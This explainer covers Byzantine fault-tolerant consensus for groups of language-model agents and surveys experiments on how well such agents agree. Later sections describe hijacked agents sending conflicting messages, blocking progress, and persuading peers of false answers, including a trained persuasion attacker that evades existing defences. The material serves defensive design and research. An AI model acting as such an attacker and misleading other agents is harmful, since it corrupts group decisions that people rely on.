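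Unanimity is the extreme case, k = 0. The group never makes conflicting decisions as long as at least one agent is non-faulty, but any single agent can stop it permanently. With k = 1, any two agents can stop it, so the statement that ten agents "tolerate seven Byzantine members" is true only of safety.

This trade suits the database change, where a delay does little harm. If an outage silences two of ten agents but the designer allowed for only one, the group waits and then carries on. If eight agents lie, conflicting decisions become possible, though the signed votes may later show which agents supported both.

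A large quorum can also guard against bad approvals if agents support a change only when their own model has approved it. For example, a quorum of nine with seven liars still contains two non-faulty reviewers. But under this rule, a careful reviewer who votes "reject" blocks the change just as a crashed agent would, so the designer has to count expected disagreement towards k.

### Letting each reader choose

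*Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Malkhi, Nayak and Ren, 2019) lets different readers of the same votes apply different quorums. The agents use one fixed quorum to certify a proposal, and each reader decides how many votes to require before treating it as final. Safety depends on the overlap between the two quorums.

Suppose ten agents certify proposals with seven votes. A tool that edits a comment in the database might also require seven votes, which makes it safe against three faulty agents and able to proceed if three are silent. A tool that drops a column might require nine. Any seven agents and any nine agents out of the ten have at least six in common, so this tool is safe against five faulty agents, but it can proceed only if no more than one is silent. Each additional vote required lets the tool tolerate one more faulty agent but one fewer silent agent.

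Two readers whose assumptions are both correct never reach conflicting decisions. A reader that assumes too few liars may act on a decision that the group later reverses. Malkhi and colleagues suggest that the reader then undo what it can and require more votes in future. A database tool can't always undo its actions, since a dropped column may be unrecoverable.

Malkhi and colleagues also introduce the alive-but-corrupt fault. An agent with this fault tries to cause conflicting decisions, but helps the group make progress if it can't. This is plausible on a blockchain, where members can profit from a conflicting payment and also earn fees while the service runs. It is less convincing for AI agents, because an attacker may want to block a security fix, and an agent stuck in a loop blocks the group without any motive. The safety limit applies to the total number of faulty agents, whatever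 their motives, so if agents assumed to be alive-but-corrupt block progress after all, the group loses only liveness.

### When nobody knows whether deadlines will hold

Protocols that rely on deadlines tolerate more faults but may lose safety when messages are late. Blum and colleagues proved that one protocol can tolerate tₛ faulty agents in a synchronous network and tₐ in an asynchronous one, without the agents knowing which network they are in, if and only if tₐ + 2tₛ < n. Their result covers tₐ < n/3 ≤ tₛ < n/2.

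Ten agents can tolerate four faulty members while deadlines hold and one when they don't, since 1 + 2 × 4 < 10. An ordinary asynchronous protocol would tolerate three in both cases.

The protocol runs in two stages. The agents first vote with Dolev–Strong for a fixed time, equal to the number of agents multiplied by the assumed maximum message delay. With ten agents and a maximum delay of two seconds, this takes 20 seconds. Each agent then enters the result, or its original proposal if the first stage gave no result, into a randomised asynchronous protocol.

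If messages were on time, all non-faulty agents enter the second stage with the same value, and the asynchronous protocol is designed to preserve a unanimous value even with tₛ faults. If messages were late, the first stage may give different agents different results. But the first stage cannot overturn a unanimous proposal while at most tₐ agents are faulty, because an agent accepts a result only if at least 2tₐ + 1 of the broadcasts delivered a value. The second stage then resolves any differences.

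The limit comes from the argument with the pairs P, Q and R, but with groups of unequal size. Suppose ten agents had to tolerate four faults when messages arrive on time and two when messages are late. P and R could have four members each and Q two, and the same attack by Q would then make P and R decide differently.

The protocol gives no guarantee if four agents are hijacked while messages are late. A designer shouldn't assume these two failures are independent, because an attacker who controls four agents may also be able to slow the others down.

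## Tasks that need less than consensus

Signatures, deadlines and trusted hardware change the assumptions but keep consensus as the goal. Changing the goal may take fewer resources, because much of what agents do together doesn't require consensus. A task doesn't need consensus if two of the seven agents can act at the same moment, before hearing from each other, and the combined result is acceptable whatever they did. The agents have to coordinate actions that can be harmless separately but harmful together.

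The database change fails this test. One agent may check that no service writes to the column and then drop the column. Meanwhile, another agent may check that the column exists and then start a service that writes to it. Each check was correct when it was made, but the new service now writes to a missing column.

Weakening only validity while still requiring exact agreement doesn't help much, and a designer gains more by relaxing what the agents have to agree on. *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* considers a validity rule that restricts the decision only when every agent is non-faulty and all propose the same value. With signatures and firm deadlines, Dolev–Strong satisfies this rule for any f below n. If the protocol must also work when messages are late, f has to be below n/2, even if no agent is faulty while messages are late. The same limit applies to every non-trivial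 validity rule.

### Reliable broadcast

Bracha's consensus protocol of 1987 contains a broadcast procedure that is useful by itself. It lets one agent send a message so that non-faulty agents never accept different versions, and if one of them accepts it, all eventually do. It needs n ≥ 3f + 1 but no signatures, deadlines or coin tosses. With seven agents and f = 2, it works as follows:

1. The sender sends its message to everyone.
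2. An agent that receives the message sends everyone an "echo" with the same content. It echoes only the first version it receives.
3. An agent that holds five matching echoes sends everyone a "ready" with that content. Three matching "ready" messages are also enough. An agent sends only one "ready".
4. An agent accepts the content once it holds five matching "ready" messages.

For other group sizes, an agent sends "ready" after receiving more than (n + f)/2 echoes or f + 1 "ready" messages, and it accepts after receiving 2f + 1 "ready" messages.

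A hijacked sender might tell some agents that the backup succeeded and others that it failed. As in PBFT, any two sets of five agents share a non-faulty one. That shared agent echoes only one version, so at most one version can collect five echoes. The first non-faulty agent to send "ready" for a version must have relied on echoes, because two hijacked agents can't supply three "ready" messages. Non-faulty agents therefore send "ready" only for the same version. When one of them accepts it, at least three of its five "ready" messages came from non-faulty agents, which sent them to everyone. Every other non-faulty agent eventually receives those three and sends its own "ready", so all non-faulty agents receive the five they need to accept that version.

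The procedure is consistent with FLP because it may never finish if the sender is faulty. If the hijacked sender gives different agents two versions of a message and neither version gets five echoes, no agent accepts either one, and no agent can tell whether more echoes are coming. Only that message is lost, and the agents can continue with other work.

One broadcast takes 6 + 42 + 42 = 90 messages. It suits announcements such as test results and warnings, but agents may accept announcements from different senders in different orders. Cachin, Mićić and colleagues note in *Quick Order Fairness* (2021) that delivering all messages to everyone in the same order is equivalent to running a series of consensus decisions. If the group has to act on whichever of two announcements came first, it needs consensus.

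### Data that merges in any order

Suppose the seven agents search the company's code for services that use the column, and add each finding to a shared list. The order of the findings doesn't matter, so two agents that have received the same findings have the same list. Engineers call data structures designed to merge this way conflict-free replicated data types, and use them in software such as collaborative text editors and note-taking tools.

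Kleppmann and Howard (2020), in *Byzantine Eventual Consistency and the Fundamental Limits of Peer-to-Peer Databases*, proved that the non-faulty members of a peer-to-peer database can keep their copies converging and preserve every invariant, however many other members are Byzantine, if and only if their transactions are invariant-confluent. An invariant is a condition that the data must always satisfy, such as "the balance is never negative". Transactions are invariant-confluent if any two that each preserve the invariant separately also preserve it when a member applies both. The result applies to asynchronous and partially synchronous systems, and assumes that a member must be able to complete a transaction while one other member is unreachable.

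Adding signed findings to a list needs less than consensus, because no combination of additions makes an earlier one invalid. If six of seven agents are hijacked, they can fill the list with false findings, but they can't forge the non-faulty agent's signature. They also can't remove that agent's entries if the list accepts only additions.

Spending from a shared budget doesn't qualify. Suppose seven agents have $700 left for test runs, and five of them are hijacked. The other two, A and B, pay $500 and $400 at the same moment, while messages between them are slow. Each must be able to pay without hearing from the other, which may have crashed, and the hijacked agents tell neither about the other's payment. By the time the messages arrive, the group has overspent by $200. Claiming a job that no other agent has claimed fails for the same reason, but adding money to the budget is safe.

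A hijacked agent can still equivocate by sending one finding to A and a different one to B. Bracha's procedure would let the group accept at most one of them. For a shared list, A and B can exchange what they have and keep both, but they need a reliable way to notice the difference. Kleppmann and Howard show that counting messages is not enough. If the hijacked agent labels both findings as its twelfth, A and B each count twelve and wrongly conclude that their lists match. Each message should instead contain hashes (short fingerprints computed from content) of the messages before it. A and B compare the hashes of their latest messages and request any message they lack, then its missing predecessors, until they reach messages that both have.

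This method depends on signatures and on a path between any two non-faulty agents that doesn't pass through a faulty one, such as a hijacked orchestrator.

Often only part of a task needs consensus. Kleppmann and Howard give the example of an auction, where members can collect bids without consensus and need it only to choose the winner. The agents could likewise collect findings without consensus and run PBFT once, for the final vote.

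A designer can also divide the budget so that payments no longer conflict. Each of the seven agents gets $100 that only it can spend. It numbers its payments and announces them by reliable broadcast, and the others accept a payment only if they have accepted all of that agent's earlier ones and the total stays within $100. A hijacked agent can waste its share but can't spend it twice, because the group never accepts two payments from it with the same number. This again requires n ≥ 3f + 1, but no leader, timeout or coin. However, an agent that needs $150 has to wait for another to transfer some of its share.

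### Values that are close but not equal

Approximate agreement requires only that the non-faulty agents' final values differ by at most a chosen tolerance and stay within the range of the values those agents started with. For example, if each agent estimates how many minutes the database change will take and pauses its own services for that long, it does no harm if one pauses for 30 minutes and another for 30.5. Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, credit Dolev and colleagues with introducing this task in 1986 as a way to get around the FLP impossibility result. Deterministic agents can complete it even without deadlines for message delivery, but tolerating f faulty agents still requires at least 3f + 1 agents in total.

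The usual method is a trimming filter. In each round, every agent sends its value to all the others, then sorts the n values it has, including its own, and discards the f lowest and f highest. One update rule is to move to the midpoint of the lowest and highest remaining values. The table shows one round with seven agents and f = 2, where the non-faulty agents start at 20, 24, 30, 32 and 40 minutes and the two hijacked agents send different values to different agents.

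| Agent | Own value | False values received | Values kept | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0, 0 | 20, 24, 30 | 25 |
| B | 24 | 0, 0 | 20, 24, 30 | 25 |
| C | 30 | 0, 100 | 24, 30, 32 | 28 |
| D | 32 | 100, 100 | 30, 32, 40 | 35 |
| E | 40 | 100, 100 | 30, 32, 40 | 35 |

The spread falls from 20 minutes to 10, and no attack could have kept it larger. Because at most two values are false, the filter removes any false value below 20 or above 40. Two false values also can't push the median of the non-faulty values, 30, outside the range each agent keeps. Each midpoint therefore lies between 25 (halfway from 20 to 30) and 35 (halfway from 30 to 40). The spread at least halves in every round and is below one minute after five rounds.

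The hijacked agents can still influence the result. If both send 40 to everyone, all the non-faulty agents keep 30, 32 and 40 and move to 35. The filter guarantees only that the result is between 20 and 40, inclusive.

When messages have no delivery deadline, an agent can wait for only n − f values, and two agents may receive values from different agents. Under these conditions, the simple method of Dolev and colleagues needs 5f + 1 agents, or eleven for f = 2. Vaidya and Garg report that Abraham, Amit and Dolev later reduced this to 3f + 1 with a more complicated algorithm.

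Approximate agreement is not enough if small differences can change what the agents do. If agents cancel the change when the estimate exceeds 30 minutes, estimates of 29.8 and 30.2 lead to opposite decisions. Rounding to integers doesn't solve this. Anand and Pappas, who tried a trimming filter on language-model agents, point out that integers less than 1 apart must be equal, but the halving argument relies on midpoints that may not be integers. Suppose three agents are at 25, two are at 26, and everyone rounds halves up. The two hijacked agents can each send 0 to three agents, which then choose 25, and 100 to the other two. After trimming, those two are left with 25, 26 and 26, and they round the midpoint, 25.5, up to 26. The hijacked agents can repeat this every round and prevent agreement forever.

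The values must also represent quantities. *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* notes that the range is meaningless when numbers only label candidates in a vote. If 1 stands for "approve", 2 for "defer" and 3 for "reject", a group split between approval and rejection could settle on "defer", which nobody wanted.

### Agreeing on vectors

Some tasks require agreement on several numbers at once. Vaidya and Garg give an example with four agents, one of them faulty. Applied to the database change, each agent assigns probabilities to "approve", "reject" and "defer", and the three non-faulty agents hold (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). If they agree on each number separately, they may settle on (1/6, 1/6, 1/6). Each number is within the range of the non-faulty agents' values, but the probabilities add up to 1/2 instead of 1.

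Vaidya and Garg therefore require the result to lie in the convex hull of the non-faulty vectors, the set of all their weighted averages. For points on a sheet of paper, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. For vectors of d numbers, exact agreement in a synchronous system needs n ≥ max(3f + 1, (d + 1)f + 1). Approximate agreement in an asynchronous system needs n ≥ (d + 2)f + 1, a bound that Mendes and Herlihy also published in 2013.

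The number of agents needed depends on the number of dimensions, d. Suppose three agents hold the corners of a triangle and one of them may be faulty. Since nobody knows which, the result must lie in the hull of every pair, which is a side of the triangle. This is impossible because no point is on all three sides. In three dimensions, four agents at the corners of a triangular pyramid have the same problem with its four faces. In general, d + 1 agents can't tolerate one fault. It follows that (d + 1)f agents can't tolerate f faults, because each of d + 1 machines could run f agents, as in the proof of the 3f + 1 limit.

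When the synchronous bound holds, the agents use Byzantine broadcast so that they all have the same n vectors. They then choose a point that lies in the convex hull of every set of n − f vectors. At least one of these sets contains only vectors from non-faulty agents, so the point is valid. Such a point always exists because, by Tverberg's theorem, the vectors can be divided into f + 1 groups whose hulls share a point. Removing any f vectors leaves at least one group complete, so the shared point is in the hull of the remaining n − f.

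| Numbers per vector, d | Synchronous, f = 1 | Synchronous, f = 2 | Asynchronous, f = 1 | Asynchronous, f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| 10 | 12 | 23 | 13 | 25 |
| 768 | 770 | 1,539 | 771 | 1,541 |

The last row applies to text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, commonly 768 of them. If agents merged their written answers by agreeing on an embedding of that length, tolerating a single hijacked agent would take 770 agents even with firm deadlines. The linear program that Vaidya and Garg use to find a valid point would have 592,898 variables. The resulting average might also not be the embedding of any actual text. Agents can instead aim for a vector near most of the non-faulty ones, as some scoring methods do with the geometric median, but such a vector may lie outside the hull.

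A result within the non-faulty range or hull can also be wrong. In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) gave each of four language-model agents one private fact about the following week's staffing needs. For some job roles, every fact changed demand in the same direction, so the correct number lay outside the range of the agents' initial estimates, and a trimming filter on those estimates could not have produced it. Groups that shared their explanations ended with an accurate answer in 221 of 240 runs, compared with 8 of 240 for groups that exchanged only numbers. This suggests that agents should share facts before forming the estimates that enter the protocol. However, Gao's agents were not under attack. A hijacked agent could share a false fact and shift every non-faulty estimate, and the protocol would then keep the result within the wrong range.

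### Requiring a non-faulty agent's own proposal

With more than two possible values, the usual validity rule allows a decision that no non-faulty agent proposed, and ruling this out can take more agents. *Distributed Consensus Revisited* (Neiger, 1993) showed that the number of non-faulty processors needed depends on the number of possible values. Under Neiger's limit, as stated in *Exact Fault-Tolerant Consensus with Voting Validity* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the task is unsolvable if n ≤ mf, where m is the number of possible values.

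Suppose seven agents, of which up to two may be faulty (f = 2), choose between "approve", "reject", "defer" and "ask a human". Two agents propose each of the first three options, one proposes the fourth, and all seven otherwise follow the protocol. If the group decides "defer", the two agents that proposed it may be the faulty ones, so the group may have chosen an option that no non-faulty agent proposed. The same is true of every other option, because none was proposed by more than two agents. Signatures don't prevent this, because the faulty agents don't need to forge messages or send conflicting ones.

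If the designer removes "ask a human", leaving three options, seven agents are enough to tolerate two hijacked ones. At least one option must have three supporters, so at least one of its supporters is not hijacked. In a synchronous system, the agents can use the generals' procedure to obtain the same list of seven proposals and choose the most common. The exact condition in such a system is that n exceeds both 3f and mf, where n is the number of agents, f is the maximum number hijacked, and m is the number of options.

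| Possible values, m | Agents needed, f = 1 | Agents needed, f = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 51 | 52 | 103 |

York University's *Exercise #6* (2008) asks students to prove that one case is impossible, with 13 processes, three faults and five values. Thirteen processes could tolerate four faults under the usual rule, but here they can form five groups of at most three, each proposing a different value.

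The row for 51 values applies to the trials by Anand and Pappas, in which agents had to agree on an integer from 0 to 50. If the result had to be some non-faulty agent's own number, it would take 52 agents to tolerate one attacker and 358 to tolerate seven. If the result only has to lie within the range of the non-faulty agents' numbers, four agents can tolerate one attacker.

Splitting a decision into smaller ones doesn't avoid the limit. *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs* (2012) describes a group that agrees on a number by deciding one binary digit at a time, and notes that the result may be a number that no non-faulty member proposed. For example, if three agents propose 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110 in binary), the majority for each digit is 1, so the group decides 111, which is 7.

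Guaranteeing that agents choose the option with the most non-faulty support is harder still. Xu and colleagues describe ten agents, three of them Byzantine, where the seven non-faulty votes are three for option 0, two for option 1 and one each for options 2 and 3. Option 0 should win, but if the three Byzantine agents vote for option 1, option 1 leads five to three. They show that an option is guaranteed to win only if it leads every other option by more than f non-faulty votes.

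Late messages make the required margin larger. Cachin and colleagues study groups that should process two requests in the order in which most non-faulty members received them. They note that no protocol can guarantee this if the margin is below 2f, because the group may have to decide with f false votes and without f genuine votes for the leading request. With three requests, a fair order may not exist. If three agents receive them in the orders a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, then two of the three received a before b, two received b before c, and two received c before a.

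### What this means for open-ended text

If agents can answer in free text, the number of possible values has no practical limit. Seven agents can write seven different migration scripts, and no protocol can then guarantee that the chosen script comes from a non-faulty agent, even with f = 1. Adding agents doesn't help if each writes something different.

One alternative is to let the group decide nothing. *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* describes a rule under which the agents agree either on a non-faulty agent's proposal or on a special symbol for "no result". Seven agents could accept a script only if at least three submitted exactly the same text. Because language models rarely produce identical long texts, the group would usually end with no result.

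Another option is to check the text instead of who wrote it. Cachin and colleagues describe external validity, under which the decision must pass a test that every agent can run efficiently. The test might require that a script runs without errors on a copy of the database and leaves every other column unchanged. In protocols such as PBFT, each agent runs the test on a proposal before supporting it. The accepted script may still come from a hijacked agent and do damage that the test doesn't cover, such as granting someone access to the table. The test must also give every agent the same result, which rules out having a language model judge the script.

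A third possibility is to turn the writing task into a vote, in which the agents first agree on a shortlist of scripts and then each vote for one. With seven agents and f = 2, a shortlist of up to three scripts guarantees that at least one non-faulty agent voted for the winning script, though a hijacked agent may have written it. With four scripts, the same guarantee requires at least nine agents.

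## How well language-model agents agree in experiments

In the protocols described so far, a model may form an agent's first proposal, but fixed rules determine the later steps. Many agent systems instead let the models talk to each other, choose each next step and judge when they have agreed. Researchers have measured how often such groups succeed, in many cases on tasks that a few lines of ordinary code would always solve.

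### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a whole number. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50 and had no reason to prefer any number. In each round, it sent everyone a number and a short justification, read what the others sent, and voted to stop or continue. A run ended when at least two thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counted as valid consensus if all non-faulty agents then held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

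When no agent is faulty, ordinary programs can reach agreement in one round if each sends its starting number to the others and all take the lowest. In the experiment, agents running on the open models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B reached valid consensus in only 41.6% of 600 runs without faulty agents.

| Runs without faulty agents | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
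| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt warns of possible Byzantine agents | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt without the warning | 75.4% |

Many runs timed out. The agents lacked a shared rule for choosing among the numbers. Their instructions were to look at what most agents were proposing, but sixteen random numbers rarely include a majority, and nothing made the agents break ties in the same way. The FLP impossibility result does not explain the timeouts, because every message arrived within its round and no agent crashed.

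The warning about Byzantine agents lowered the success rate even though none were present. The other prompt tells the agents that everyone is honest, although Berdoz and colleagues describe it as leaving out any reference to Byzantine agents. The difference of 16 percentage points is therefore between a warning and a reassurance, and a prompt with neither might produce a success rate anywhere in between.

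### Adding attackers

Berdoz and colleagues then combined eight non-faulty Qwen3-14B agents with one to four Byzantine ones and ran each combination 25 times. Even one Byzantine agent made agreement much rarer. Most failures were losses of liveness, in which the group ran out of rounds. The group rarely stopped on an invalid result.

The design of the game makes this kind of failure more likely. Attackers can vote on whether to stop, and they are told that voting to continue is usually best. With three attackers there are 11 agents, and stopping takes eight votes, so if the attackers all vote to continue, a single hesitant non-faulty agent can keep the game going. The prompt that warns of attackers also tells non-faulty agents that to win, "ALL agents must propose the SAME value". An attacker can make that impossible by proposing a different value. The same prompt later requires only the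 non-faulty agents to match, but a model that follows the earlier instruction would never vote to stop while an attacker's value differs.

Berdoz and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one Byzantine strategy. An attacker that tried to cause a false decision, and voted to stop as soon as the other agents were divided, might have produced more invalid results.

Anand and Pappas used a similar game in their trials of a trimming filter with 15 non-faulty Llama agents. The agents exchanged numbers without justifications, saw only the previous round, and played for a fixed number of rounds. Without the filter, they often failed with two attackers, well within the limit of seven. The table shows the success rates at three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

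| Temperature | No attackers, no filter | Two attackers, no filter | Two attackers, filter | Four attackers, no filter | Four attackers, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Each percentage comes from only ten trials, so the individual values are unreliable. For example, unfiltered groups with two attackers succeeded in 40%, 70% and 20% of trials when the game lasted 10, 20 and 30 rounds, which shows no clear trend. With six attackers, they failed in all 30 trials across the three game lengths. The filter's advantage is too consistent to be chance, but its reliability is less certain. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 72%. The main comparison used 30 trials, and even 30 successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 89%. A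 designer would need about 300 trials without a failure to show that a group fails less than 1% of the time.

In another test, Anand and Pappas set the filter to remove the six lowest and six highest numbers, with only zero, two or four attackers present. The filtered groups agreed in every trial. Without attackers, the filter raised the success rate from 60% to 100%, so part of its benefit seems unrelated to attacks. Removing twelve of fifteen numbers leaves each agent with three near the middle, and these are nearly the same for every agent.

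The filter was less useful on a second network, where some pairs of agents had no direct link. It can guarantee approximate agreement there with up to four attackers if agents also follow a fixed rule for updating their numbers. But with up to four attackers, agents without the filter already agreed in most trials, which Anand and Pappas attribute to the many remaining links.

On both networks, the model still chose the next number after the filter had trimmed the list, so the mathematical guarantee doesn't apply. One filtered trial with four attackers failed even though the group was within the limit. If code had instead chosen the number by taking the median of the list, all non-faulty agents would have agreed after one round, because every attacker sent the same number to everyone.

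### Why these games don't test the 3f + 1 limit

The attackers in Berdoz and colleagues' game, like those in the Llama trials, cannot send different messages to different agents, so neither game tests the limit itself. All non-faulty agents hold the same list, so applying a fixed rule to it would make them agree, however many attackers there were. If a group fails to agree when the number of attackers is within the limit, this shows only that the models did not follow a good protocol.

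A real test would let a faulty agent send different numbers to different recipients. It would also give the non-faulty agents a protocol proved correct for 3f + 1 agents, and compare groups of 3f and 3f + 1 agents.

The success rates of the two studies are not comparable either, because the studies define "valid consensus" differently. Anand and Pappas count any common number as valid. Agents that always answered 25 would score perfectly, as would agents that all adopted an attacker's number. Their game also ends after a fixed number of rounds, and they count a group that is still converging at that point as having reached "invalid consensus", whereas Berdoz and colleagues would record it as out of time.

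The experiments used a much stricter rule, that the agreed number must have been some non-faulty agent's starting number. With 51 possible numbers, Neiger's limit requires at least 52 agents to tolerate even one attacker, so no protocol could have guaranteed valid consensus in the experiments' groups of nine to twelve. This limit doesn't explain the failures, however, because the groups rarely settled on an invalid number.

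### Stronger models and larger groups

More capable models agree more often. In the *AGENTSNET* benchmark (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025), 4 to 16 agents, none of them faulty, must all choose 0 or all choose 1, and each can message only its neighbours in a network. Groups running Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Flash always succeeded, while those running Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded 69% of the time and those running Llama 4 Scout 67%. Some models did worse when the group had to choose exactly one leader, and groups running Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded only 19% of the time.

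Agents that reach agreement in small groups can fail to do so in large ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 85% of the small consensus tasks, but its success rate fell to nearly zero with 100 agents, even though always choosing 0 would have solved the task at any size. Grötschla and colleagues found in the transcripts that some groups settled on a strategy too late to carry it out, and some agents followed a plan without telling their neighbours. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) reports that each model has a critical group size, above which its agents do not come to agree on an arbitrary choice. For some of the most capable models tested, that size was larger than the groups in which humans typically reach such agreement.

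Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, gave agents a reason to disagree. Each of 36 agents repeatedly chooses red or blue and sees its neighbours' choices. Half of the agents earn more if everyone chooses red and half if everyone chooses blue, but nobody earns anything unless the choice is unanimous within 50 rounds. Six older open models agreed in 165 of 2,160 games. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed in 129 of 180, and its success depended heavily on the network:

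| Network | GPT-5.6 Sol, messages to neighbours | GPT-5.6 Sol, no messages |
|---|---|---|
| A few highly connected hubs | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Small world, with random shortcuts | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Nine tight clusters of four | 18 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

GPT-5.6 Sol mostly followed the majority of its neighbours. In a tightly clustered network, this can leave a red cluster next to a blue one. Every agent then matches most of its neighbours, so none has a reason to switch. Messages helped because agents used them to describe what lay beyond their own cluster. A stronger model therefore doesn't make up for missing links, and designers should test the network their agents will use.

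### Agreement without accuracy, and accuracy without agreement

In the number games, it doesn't matter which value the group chooses. Gao also measured whether groups chose the right answer, in 1,872 runs with three GPT-5.6 and three Claude 5.5 models and no attackers. In the staffing task where explanations helped, four agents each contribute one fact. In a second task, six agents also have to reconcile their facts: two facts describe the same contract in different units, and another is about a new contract that was later cancelled.

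The group's answer is the median of its members' estimates for each job role. Gao counts this answer as accurate if it is within one worker of the correct number for every role, and counts the members as agreeing if their estimates differ by at most one worker. Each row of the table covers 240 runs of ten rounds. In the "filler" condition, agents sent their numbers with a fixed sentence that contained no facts.

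| Task | What agents shared | Accurate | Agreeing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling facts | Numbers and explanations | 92.1% | 92.9% | 91.7% |
| Pooling facts | Numbers only | 3.3% | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| Pooling facts | Numbers and filler | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Reconciling facts | Numbers and explanations | 68.3% | 41.7% | 38.3% |
| Reconciling facts | Numbers only | 0.8% | 15.8% | 0.4% |
| Reconciling facts | Numbers and filler | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

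When agents exchanged only numbers in the reconciling task, 37 of the 38 groups that agreed were wrong. When they explained themselves, 72 of the 240 groups had an accurate median even though their members disagreed. Such disagreement is harmless if one program acts on the median, but not if each agent acts on its own estimate. Nobody had asked the agents to agree, so their disagreement wasn't a failure to follow instructions.

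The averages hide large differences between models. With explanations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was both accurate and in agreement in all 40 reconciling runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 38, and GPT-5.6 Sol in only 5. Almost every model did well at pooling, the easier task, so testing only pooling would not have shown these differences.

Gao also removed members during the exchange, which resembles a crash fault. When a member that had explained its estimates left without notice, 41 of 48 groups still ended accurate and in agreement, compared with 43 of 48 groups whose membership did not change. When the departing member had sent only numbers, 20 of 48 did. The explanations stayed in the other members' message history, so the departed member's fact was still available to them. Gao ran each combination of model and task instance only once, so small differences are unreliable.

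### When to treat an answer as final

Agents that keep revising can also abandon a good answer. In the reconciling task, 193 groups that shared explanations were accurate at some point, but 37 of them later became inaccurate, at least for a while. A protocol such as PBFT avoids this by making decisions final, but someone still has to determine when a changing answer is ready to be made final.

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, describe Aegean, a protocol that uses code to decide when agents have agreed. A leader sends the agents' answers and reasoning to everyone, and the agents revise their answers. The leader's code accepts an answer once enough agents have given it for a set number of consecutive rounds. Suppose three agents answer 17, 17 and 13, then answer 13, 17 and 13 after reading one another's reasoning. A majority vote in the first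 round would return 17. If the code requires the same majority answer for two consecutive rounds, it runs a third round and returns 13 if that answer still has a majority.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accepting the first majority gave 85% accuracy. Requiring two rounds raised this to about 98%, and longer waits added time without improving accuracy. Aegean also avoids waiting for every agent. On harder problems from AIME, a maths competition, the slowest of three models averaged 370.6 seconds per round and the fastest 5.8. On the school problems, each of the three models was sometimes the slowest, so removing one would not have eliminated the delays.

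Aegean handles only crash faults, and it replaces the usual agreement property with a guarantee that later answers are never worse than earlier ones. This guarantee holds only if an agent that reads several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. Ruan and colleagues consider this assumption supported by their tests, which show only that agents tend to improve. On AIME, Llama 3.1-8B rose from 3% to 54.4% after reading solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which was right 70% of the time. If the assumption always held, Llama would have reached at least 70%.

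### When one agent argues for a falsehood

An attacker can do more damage by changing what the other agents believe. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds, using six small and medium-sized models. After each round, they privately asked each non-faulty agent for its answer. Without an attacker, 0.6% of these agents ended with the chosen false answer. One attacker that kept asserting that answer raised the share to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%.

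One attacker in ten is well below the one-third limit, but no consensus protocol protects against an attacker that persuades the other agents of a false answer. The persuaded agents still count as non-faulty because their error is semantic. If all nine propose the false answer, the usual validity rule even requires the group to choose it.

Adding peers did little to protect agents from an attacker. On the same questions, one attacker convinced 45.6% of agents that faced it alone and 39.3% of those in a group of ten, a difference that was not statistically significant. Someone reading the discussion would also have missed much of the attackers' influence. With three attackers, agents privately gave the false answer in 51.6% of turns but publicly endorsed it in 19.7%.

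*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) reports a similar effect when each agent holds part of the evidence, with most of the damage appearing as soon as agents hear one another's testimony. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to persuade other agents. It reduced agreement among three of them from 46% to 14% and remained effective under existing Byzantine defences.

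The number games with attackers used models of at most 14 billion parameters. The GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 groups faced no attackers, so the success of these stronger models is not evidence that they can resist attackers.

### What to leave to the model

Models are useful for tasks that need judgement, and code is better when all agents must apply the same rule. For the database change, each agent's model can judge whether the change is safe, explain why, and decide whether two reports describe the same bug. Code should count the votes, break ties, enforce deadlines and finalise the result. Code should also assign jobs. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) found conflicts over shared work and extra communication when teams of up to five agents chose their own programming tasks.

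Aegean allows a model to decide whether two answers are the same. If each agent's own model makes this comparison, two non-faulty agents may count the same votes differently. Fixed options such as "approve" and "reject" avoid this problem.

It is harder to decide whether agents should talk before they vote. Exchanging explanations made Gao's groups far more accurate, but it also let a single attacker mislead many of the agents in the study by Huang and colleagues. A designer can have the code record each agent's verdict before and after the discussion. If five agents reject the change at first and four switch after reading one colleague's argument, the code can hold the change until a person checks that argument.

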